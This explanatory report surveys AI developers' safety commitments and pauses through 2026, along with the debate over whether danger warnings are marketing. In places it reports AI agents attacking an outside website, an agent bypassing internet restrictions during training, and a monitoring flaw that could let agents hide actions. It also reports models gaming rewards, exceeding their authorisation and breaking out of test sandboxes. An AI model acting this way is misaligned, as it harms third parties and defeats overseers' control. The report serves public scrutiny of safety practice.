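Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the Index penalises companies that release their models for anyone to download and modify, and that its customers can build in whatever safeguards they need. This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from training a model's safeguards away, which a company can hardly do once it has given its model away. But a company that releases its models openly can still publish a safety framework, which Mistral promised in Seoul to publish. Mistral also didn't answer the survey, although the institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that his staff had contacted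 it "many, many times", according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI didn't answer either. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and that more than half now took part, up from almost none at first. Participation has grown that much over the life of the Index, but it has recently stalled. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that five of eight companies responded in December 2025. In July 2026, five of nine did.

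### Where the rankings agree and disagree

The three sets of scores cover different years and different companies, but they overlap enough for a rough comparison.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
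| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F |

For the eight of these companies that have both a White House score and a framework score, the two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.86. OpenAI and Anthropic lead in all three sets of scores. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because all the scorers relied heavily on company publications, and a large company with many policy staff can publish more. SaferAI also supplied the institute with its indicators and some of its evidence on safety frameworks, although the institute's reviewers gave their own grades.

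OpenAI scored 83% in one study and 33% in another because the researchers set different standards. In the first, a company could get a point for any published evidence that it had done roughly what it promised the White House. The second, by SaferAI, judged companies by what outsiders expect of an airline or a nuclear plant. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much danger a company has removed.

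Whether Google or Meta ranks higher depends on what the scorers were assessing. SaferAI put Meta one point ahead because Meta described specific ways in which its models could contribute to a catastrophe, while Google left itself more freedom with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, an independent project that also considers companies' research and other conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. The Index also ranks Google higher, even on safety frameworks alone, where Google got a C and Meta a C-. By then Google had extended its framework to cover manipulation and internal use of its models.

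G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, came third in SaferAI's ranking with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google. This result needs particular caution because SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, so it was partly marking its own work. SaferAI discloses its role in a footnote, but a reader who sees only the table would not know about it. The score may still be deserved, since people who know what a good framework contains should be able to help write one.

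### What an auditor could see

All these scorers have to trust the companies. The Future of Life Institute admits it cannot verify individual claims and must assume official reports are truthful. SaferAI says that, without independent audits, outsiders can't tell a careful company that publishes little from a careless one that publishes a lot.

An auditor with access to internal records could make that distinction. To check the promise about model weights, for instance, the auditor could compare a list of everyone able to copy the weights with a list of those whose jobs require it, then look for copies in the access logs. The auditor wouldn't have to publish either list. An auditor could also find out whether a safety test took place before or after a release, and whether executives overruled the people who ran it. The Index criticises OpenAI's framework for allowing leaders to override the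 company's Safety Advisory Group. Outsiders can read that rule, but only someone with access to the minutes could say how often leaders have used it.

However, the company usually chooses and pays the people who examine it. The institute's reviewers found that almost no company had obtained a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind offered payment to their outside testers, and other companies disclosed little about whether testers could publish their findings. Anthropic's framework promises outside reviews of its risk reports and of whether it follows its own procedures, though one reviewer wrote that the company had "no independent audit". An audit also can't make up for a weak promise, because a company that says it "may consider" a pause will pass whether or not it pauses.

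### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering both the models they release and those they use internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though SaferAI notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to promise less, since a precise commitment is easier to break than a vague one. The fine is also small for a company with annual revenue of $30 billion, which takes in $1 million about every 18 minutes. The embarrassment of being caught would probably hurt such a company more.

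The European Union relies less on what companies choose to promise. Its AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. These developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria, so they can't satisfy the code just by writing an undemanding framework and following it. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

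SaferAI named only California and the EU in its December 2025 study as places whose rules referred to safety frameworks. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was also giving its reviewers the relevant provisions of New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as a reference for companies' duties. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, so as of December 2026 no company has a record of complying with it.

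## Pauses, withheld releases and withdrawn pledges

Fines for breaking a safety framework are too new to show how companies respond to them. AI companies have been giving things up for safety, or promising to, since before ChatGPT. Outsiders can ask how large each sacrifice was, who checked it and what other motive could explain it. Almost all the well-documented cases involve OpenAI or Anthropic.

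### Claude's late release

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research. It released Claude to the public only in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out. In CSET's brief on costly signals, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner cited this delay as an example of such a signal. They argued that Anthropic had shown it would let a rival go first to avoid speeding up a race, and that ChatGPT's launch, by contrast, had pushed other companies to cut corners.

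The delay gave OpenAI a head start with the public that Anthropic might have had. But no outsider checked why Anthropic had waited, and a young research company may have lacked the staff and computers to serve millions of users. Anthropic said in 2023 that it began to offer Claude once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed, which is about when holding back would no longer have slowed anyone down.

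The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Altman had reprimanded Toner, who was on OpenAI's board, over the brief, and had told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the brief as academic work. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, she said that she was the only member of that board with strong professional roots outside the West Coast, and that many people in and around the company were very vulnerable to what Silicon Valley thought of them. The quarrel suggests that insiders get into trouble for judging their own company's caution in public, so outsiders will hear fewer such judgments than they need, but it doesn't show whether CSET read Anthropic's delay correctly.

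### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had already secured, to be used over four years. Computing power was scarce, and chips used for safety research couldn't serve customers, so the promise looked expensive.

The promise was also vague, because OpenAI didn't say whether the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout the four years or would use up that amount by the end. It covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company doubled its supply, the team's share could fall from 20% to 10% without OpenAI breaking the promise.

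Citing people familiar with Jan Leike's safety team at OpenAI, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI pledged in July 2023, and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Leike, who resigned that month, wrote that the team had been struggling for computing power, and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune's sources and Leike may have shared the same grievances, and OpenAI never published figures that would settle the matter. The pledge may have been sincere, since nobody knew at the time how many chips ChatGPT's users would need. It was also useful for recruiting safety researchers, whether or not OpenAI meant it.

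### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework since 2023, used to contain a promise to pause development if the company's safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic offered published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports instead.

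Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to be bound by a unilateral commitment while competitors raced ahead. If only the careful developers stop, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones can no longer study the most advanced models. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, worried that the loss of clear lines could let danger grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

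Anthropic's argument about what a lone pause would achieve is reasonable. It is weaker as an excuse for withdrawing the promise, because the company also had competitors when it made the promise in 2023. A promise that applies only to a company with a significant lead also never binds a company in a close race. As far as the public knows, the old version never forced Anthropic to stop anything, so the company got credit for the promise for more than two years and withdrew it before having to act on it. Still, openly withdrawing a promise does less damage than leaving it in place with no intention of keeping it.

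California's SB 53, which fines developers for breaking their published frameworks, had come into force less than two months earlier and may have given Anthropic another reason to withdraw the pledge, though there is no public evidence that it did. The withdrawal did little lasting damage to Anthropic's standing among safety experts, who still gave it the highest grade in the AI Safety Index that July.

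### Training pauses in 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work. Much of the stopped work was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results.

| Developer | What it stopped | When work resumed | What outsiders checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release, for two weeks, and its largest planned run | Largest run restarted on 28 August | The attack, but not the pause |
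| OpenAI, September | Training and other work on its most capable models | 1 October | Earlier weaknesses, but not the repairs |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests, and riskier training environments for several weeks | Tests and most training by 31 August | METR review planned |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes "great cost and delays" to the company's new security standards, without giving figures for them. It gives a number only for monitoring, which adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Monitoring requires this extra computing power for as long as it continues, but outsiders cannot see whether OpenAI keeps it up.

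The changes were substantive on paper. OpenAI used to monitor only the work it considered riskiest, but it now requires monitoring whenever its stronger models use tools in reinforcement learning or testing. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to stop the activity, a kind of authority that many responsible-AI teams never had.

The new controls failed quickly. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports another breach on 20 September, when an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped more of its work this time, but for no more than 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI used the pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their own enclosures.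 The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before resuming training.

There is more outside evidence of the problem than of the fix. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control misbehaving AI, had examined OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026. One weakness they found could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had since patched every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two groups had not verified the repairs.

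In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also abandoned the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, but outsiders haven't seen how often or how seriously it strayed. OpenAI was already selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up only what customers would have paid for the improvement, though holding back a nearly finished product looks more expensive than pausing a training run.

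Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the pause followed the three intrusions Anthropic had disclosed in July. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, judged the pause smaller than OpenAI's. It also pointed out that Anthropic had reported no successful attacks outside its own test environments, but hadn't claimed that its models never attempted any.

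The better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity comes from before July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview in February because the model had begun to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments because they were broken or let a model earn rewards by cheating. Around the same time, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

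These measures took time and staff, and no public scandal had forced them. Commercial motives could also explain them, since a model that cheats on its tasks is a worse product and a company with weak security can lose its secrets. But an Anthropic experiment connects the April clean-up to a particular danger. Anthropic trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, then put it through simulated security tests. The model tended to break out of its enclosure and attack simulated outside systems, while Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

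Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself, and its public models also had failures. In a later post about the intrusions, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Letting evaluators in

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this would be an improvement. Outsiders used to test mostly finished models shortly before release, and such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on a company's monitors and procedures, which nobody can inspect by questioning a model.

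Apollo, which tests models for deception, has an interest in the argument because it sells or supplies this kind of work. The argument is still sound, because the summer failures at both companies happened during internal or pre-release work.

Negotiations over the terms were difficult. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible and announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November, including Apollo and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory.

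| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged files and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, with limits on talking to staff | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
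| Company's power over publication | Narrow redactions, no veto over findings | Redactions, and limits on using what staff say | Redactions, and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Can the evaluator disclose its limits? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR's agreement is the exception even at Anthropic. The company has three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest and needs approval to publish.

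So far METR has produced the only substantial test of these promises. On 5 November it published the results of an 11-week investigation into how much Anthropic's models were speeding up the company's own research. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to check each new model before it helps build the next. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a threshold that Anthropic set for itself, which it will reach when AI lets it make two years of research progress in one. By then the company plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

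In its August risk report, Anthropic denied that its models had reached the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the line. METR's best guess for October was that progress had become about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes the opinion of Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the line.

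So an evaluator that Anthropic chose publicly contradicted it on an important point, which a sham evaluator would be very unlikely to do. But readers have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, and the agreement at least let METR list what was missing.

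The pledge can't be the only reason for this report, because an 11-week investigation published on 5 November must have begun by about 20 August, more than three weeks before Amodei made his promise. The report also doesn't confirm Anthropic's public statements about its pauses. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents is separate.

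OpenAI's arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what OpenAI staff tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

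OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* calls the current arrangement a pilot, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to set it up, but he suspects a retreat. He notes that OpenAI cited its commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's stronger pledge.

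That suspicion grew in October, when OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators depend on staff to tell them where to look.

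As of December 2026, both companies have agreed to give evaluators access, but only Anthropic has come close to giving one the same access as an employee. OpenAI's assessors have published nothing from the new programme. Transluce's pilot runs into January, and Apollo's four months can't end before mid-March.

### Other reasons to stop

Any company whose agents had just attacked a stranger's website would probably stop and look for the fault. Suppose 95% of sincere developers and 80% of insincere ones would pause after such an attack. A reader who began with 30% confidence in a developer's sincerity should raise it only to about 34%. The pauses may have made the models safer, but they are weak evidence about the companies' motives.

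Legal exposure is one such motive. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The suit can't have prompted the pauses, which came before it, but OpenAI's lawyers could have seen it coming and would have wanted evidence of care. It doesn't explain the outside assessors either, because CNBC had reported in October that OpenAI was already finalising their contracts. The suit may still have affected the timing or the publicity.

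OpenAI may also have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the product wasn't ready. Businesses don't want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions, even if they aren't worried about catastrophe, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved the model too. To tell whether the motive was safety or sales, an outsider would need to know whether OpenAI's commercial staff wanted to release it and were overruled.

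OpenAI has been preparing to sell shares to the public, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Investors want new products quickly, but they also dislike lawsuits and scandals, so a planned listing could push a company toward either speed or caution. It also makes a reputation for caution worth more to a company that doesn't care about safety. Such a company might find a two-week pause too expensive in an ordinary year but worthwhile just before a listing.

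None of these motives makes a pause worthless. A model that OpenAI shelves to protect its share price can't harm anyone outside the company, and most of a model's dangers are the same whatever its maker's reasons. The motive helps predict what the company will do next time, when lawyers and investors may oppose a pause.

### The cases nobody hears about

These cases can't support an estimate of how often AI companies put safety first. They are few, and most come from two American companies that publish a great deal about themselves. The 2026 pauses in the table also aren't independent of one another, because incidents in a single summer prompted all of them.

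Companies also choose most of what outsiders learn. The public knows that Anthropic discarded three days of training in February because Anthropic disclosed it. Another developer might have discarded three weeks and told nobody, or noticed the same cheating and continued training. The public's knowledge of bad news is also incomplete. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but only a few of those incidents have received much public attention.

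A case report also cannot show what would have happened otherwise. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 16 days after it announced its summer pause. Without OpenAI's internal schedule, nobody can tell whether, or by how much, the pause delayed that launch.

Evaluators could record some of what companies leave out. Transluce has said it will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

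## The dispute over whether danger warnings are marketing

AI companies warn about their products far more often than they pause them. A pause at least delays a company, while a warning can do it no harm and may even bring in money, so many outsiders suspect that the warnings are advertisements. This suspicion has several versions, and evidence against one often doesn't refute the others.

### Advertising, distraction and capture

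The most common charge is that warnings about AI's dangers advertise its power. Richard Seymour's essay in Jacobin calls the extinction warnings "criti-hype". His argument depends on the claim that a language model no more has goals than a thermostat does. In his view, researchers may talk as if it had goals, because that helps them predict its behaviour, but they are wrong to treat those goals as real causes inside the machine that could produce further goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Seymour doesn't doubt that the people who issue the warnings believe them.

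His argument about goals isn't enough to support his conclusion. A chess program has no desires, but it still protects its queen, because moves that lose the queen tend to lose the game. Software trained to finish tasks could resist shutdown in the same way, whether or not it wanted anything.

Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, argues that the warnings are part of the sale, "intentional or not", though the risks may also be real. His argument does not depend on a theory of mind. He recalls that researchers and executives called for a moratorium in March 2023, and that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed. People who invest such sums want to believe they are buying the most powerful technology in history, and a technology that could end civilisation would fit that description.

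*AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, a Straits Times column by Parmy Olson, suggests how danger warnings might work as marketing. Studies going back to the 1940s found that speakers are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, when they admit the weaknesses of their case. An executive who volunteers that his product is dangerous sounds honest, so listeners may then believe what he says about its benefits.

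Other critics say the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Internazionale's *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), an Italian summary of Seymour's essay, cites harms such as employers using the prospect of automation to hold down wages, data centres consuming water and energy, and criminals using poorly protected systems for fraud and blackmail. Philip Ball makes a similar case in Prospect, quoting Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy at University College London, who fears that regulations built around "a future fantasy" would leave existing technology ungoverned. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) connects this criticism to the charge of advertising, arguing that exaggerated claims have encouraged armies and hospitals to use AI before it is ready.

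The third charge is regulatory capture, which happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The conservative site Hot Air makes this charge against Amodei in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). The article points out that he wants regulation that relies on outside evaluators, not a halt to AI development. It alleges that money and personal friendships connect those evaluators to Anthropic, so the company's associates would end up supervising its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of seeking capture since October 2025, according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

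These charges are hard to reconcile, because a company that uses fear only to impress customers would prefer not to be regulated, while a company that hopes to capture its regulator needs to have one.

### Two replies

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) rejects all three charges. He argues that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried as those inside them. He cites a survey of AI researchers, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Hinton quit Google in 2023 to warn the public, and Bengio turned to campaigning the same year. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried, even though he would stand to gain from sounding worried if warnings sold AI.

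Alexander also argues that company leaders were worried about AI before they had companies. In October 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a 62-page debate about superintelligence and its risks. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he told a podcast that he hoped competing developers could cooperate on safety. That year he also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company could raise more money and win.

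The 2013 debate is strong evidence that Amodei didn't invent his fears to sell Claude, but it is little help in explaining why he voices them so loudly now, or why Anthropic promotes some of them more than others. Early fears may also have helped create the industry. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* argues that people who warned about superintelligence inspired the founding of OpenAI and other laboratories by spreading the belief that it was possible and would be supremely powerful. If so, many founders were bound to be sincere, since people who thought AI would be feeble had less reason to start such a company.

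Finally, Alexander says that these plots would be "incredibly dumb". Alex Kantrowitz, who writes the newsletter Big Technology, says of the warnings of September 2026, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." His reason is that politicians responded by calling for hearings and pauses, just when AI companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations.

Kantrowitz doesn't side with those who predict doom, however. He thinks nobody can measure the risk of extinction, and that an estimate like 10% is guesswork that looks like mathematics. But he accepts that many people in Silicon Valley sincerely fear extinction, and that the attack on Hugging Face gave a glimpse of what worries them. He is more suspicious of whistleblowers' incentives than of companies', since a whistleblower can gain podcast appearances, a book deal and a job with a campaign group. He adds that this doesn't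 invalidate their warnings.

He also expected the controversy to hurt Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans to sell shares to the public. This is hard to judge. According to Hot Air, Anthropic's shares went on sale at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. That was below the $2 trillion projected in September, according to The New Republic's *Someone Should Maybe Do Something About the AI Apocalypse, Right?* But it was about four times Anthropic's valuation in February, so even if the warnings hurt the company, they didn't scare investors away.

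### What each charge predicts

The charges would be easier to assess if critics said what evidence would count against them. Here is roughly what each one predicts.

| | Warnings advertise power | Warnings distract from present harms | Warnings invite rules that exclude rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who warns? | People with AI to sell | Companies under attack for present harms | Companies ahead of their rivals |
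| When? | Around launches and share sales | When criticism of present harms grows | When the company has a lead to protect |
| What does warning cost? | Less than it earns in sales and investment | Less than rules on present harms would | Less than the new rules cost rivals |
| What do outsiders find? | Less danger than the company describes | Present harms, but little sign of the future ones | Rules that protect the company more than the public |

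The simplest version of the claim that danger warnings are advertising does not fit well with who gives them and who doesn't. Hinton and Bengio have no chatbot to sell, while Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia and profits from almost every AI company's growth, complains that American distrust of AI is holding back innovation. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* suggests a narrower version that fits better. Talk of danger supports the idea that only a few companies can build AI safely, so it helps a company that presents itself as one of them, but not Nvidia, which sells chips to careful and careless developers alike.

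The timing of the warnings is mixed evidence on whether they are marketing. More than a decade ago, the Irish writer Mark O'Connell spent months with people who feared superintelligence and had hardly any products to promote at the time. In *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026), he says he didn't believe them but found them fascinating. But the dangers company leaders choose to discuss have changed over time. Olson observes that Sam Altman spoke of "existential risk" in 2023, and that by April 2026 he and his peers were talking more about jobs and cybersecurity. They may have followed the evidence or their audience's interests, and the dates alone are not enough to tell which.

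The same change is a problem for the charge that danger warnings distract from present harms. A company that wanted people to forget about those harms would be foolish to draw attention to unemployment, yet Amodei warned in January that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years. Olson thinks that warning is exaggerated, but it gave critics of AI's effect on workers more to talk about. Experiments can test whether stories about extinction make readers care less about present harms, but it is harder to establish whether those stories take up time that lawmakers would otherwise have spent on scams or data centres.

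Some opponents of the AI industry worry that calling danger warnings marketing is itself a distraction. *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* accepts that there is plenty of hype, but argues that critics who treat AI mainly as a con will underestimate what people are already doing with it. Someone who dismisses every claim about AI's power as salesmanship will be slow to notice when employers or governments use that power against people.

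Outsiders can confirm some dangers but not others. They have good evidence that AI agents can break into computer systems without being told to. Seymour argues that the attack on Hugging Face was not a rebellion, because OpenAI had given its agents the necessary tools and relaxed their restrictions for a test. He may be right about that, but OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to attack that company. There is no comparable evidence for the risk of human extinction, and the experts who sincerely warn of it could all be wrong.

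### Why a sincere warning can still sell

A warning's effect on investors doesn't depend on the motive behind it. If they are persuaded that a technology might be too powerful to control, they are also persuaded that it is powerful. They then have to weigh the profits the technology might bring against the chance that governments will restrict it.

Suppose investors give a company a 20% chance of building something worth $10 trillion, and think that governments would have a 10% chance of preventing its sale. The company is worth

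0.20 × 0.90 × $10 trillion = $1.8 trillion.

A frightening speech then persuades investors to raise the first figure to 25% and the second to 20%. The company is now worth

0.25 × 0.80 × $10 trillion = $2 trillion.

In this invented example, the speech adds $200 billion to the company's value, even if the speaker wanted only to be honest. If the speech had raised the chance of a ban to 35%, the company would have lost $175 billion instead. At 28%, its value would not have changed.

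So whether such a plot would be foolish depends on what investors expect governments to do. They may not expect much while the president opposes new AI rules. The public may react differently. Axios cites an NBC News poll in which only 26% of American voters viewed AI positively, and reports that several chief executives privately fear a movement to ban it by the 2028 election. Warnings could help companies raise money this year but lead to that movement later.

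A company can also profit from sincere employees. It can hire people who find its technology awe-inspiring and choose the most persuasive of them to speak publicly. Each speaker would be honest, but the public would still hear a selection of views that suited the company.

### GPT-2: a warning about a harmless model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI withheld the full version, saying that people might use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released a small version first, then larger ones over the next nine months. Many engineers found this caution ridiculous. One Reddit user jokingly asked whether to withhold their own program for reading handwritten digits, a standard beginner's exercise, in case somebody misused it.

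Two computer scientists trained and published their own copy that August. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The Straits Times column concludes that nothing happened except that people became more curious about what OpenAI was building.

The charge that danger warnings are advertising fits GPT-2 fairly well. The warning came from the model's developer, OpenAI, and outsiders never found the model especially dangerous. Holding it back cost OpenAI little, because the company had no commercial product yet and so lost no sales. OpenAI did need investors, and Microsoft promised it $1 billion in July 2019, though the investment may have had nothing to do with the publicity.

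The harmless outcome doesn't prove the caution was foolish, though. OpenAI couldn't know in February what people would do with GPT-2, and releasing it in stages was an easy way to find out. The danger it described did arrive later, with better models. A Prospect essay that dismisses talk of extinction counts the flood of AI-written "slop" among the technology's real harms. OpenAI was wrong about the timing, and that mistake damaged its credibility and that of every developer that later said a model was too dangerous to release.

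### Claude Mythos Preview: a warning that outsiders could test

Olson brought up GPT-2 in April 2026 because Anthropic had just restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in several operating systems. Through its Project Glasswing programme, Anthropic gave access to only a few organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorgan Chase, so that they could repair important software before attackers used a similar model against it.

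Altman joked that this was like telling people you had built a bomb and were about to drop it on them, then offering to sell them a shelter for $100 million, but only if you accepted them as customers. HotNews.ro's *Sam Altman compară modelul Mythos cu aruncarea unei bombe* reports that in the same interview he said some people had long wanted to keep AI in the hands of a small group. That is close to the capture charge, though it comes from Anthropic's main competitor. He also conceded that there would be legitimate safety concerns and that companies would have to release very dangerous models differently.

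Olson found it hard to tell how much of the warning was scaremongering, because outsiders had no insight into the model. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, soon provided some insight by testing Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step cyberattack. The model completed every step in three of ten attempts.

With only ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. A real network may also have defences that a simulation lacks. But an attacker needs to succeed only once. If each attempt had a 30% chance of success and the victim noticed none of the failures, the attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

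Here, unlike with GPT-2, an outside body with no product to sell confirmed an important part of the developer's warning. The warning could still have been marketing, since a true claim can also be good advertising. Anthropic gave up general sales of its best model for a while, but it gained publicity and closer ties with some of the world's richest companies. Only someone with access to its accounts could say whether it gained more than it lost.

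Anthropic soon lost sales involuntarily. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that in June the US Commerce Department, citing national security, used export controls to make the company suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, and there is no public proof that Anthropic's own warnings prompted it. Still, when a company tells the public that its models are dangerous, the government may believe it and restrict them.

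### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that the posts eventually drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI.

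Coxon anticipated the charge that he was helping to sell AI, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers soften their language in public and express more fear in private. An advertiser would express more fear in public than in private, so his claim would be good evidence against the marketing charge if it were confirmed, but for now it rests on his word.

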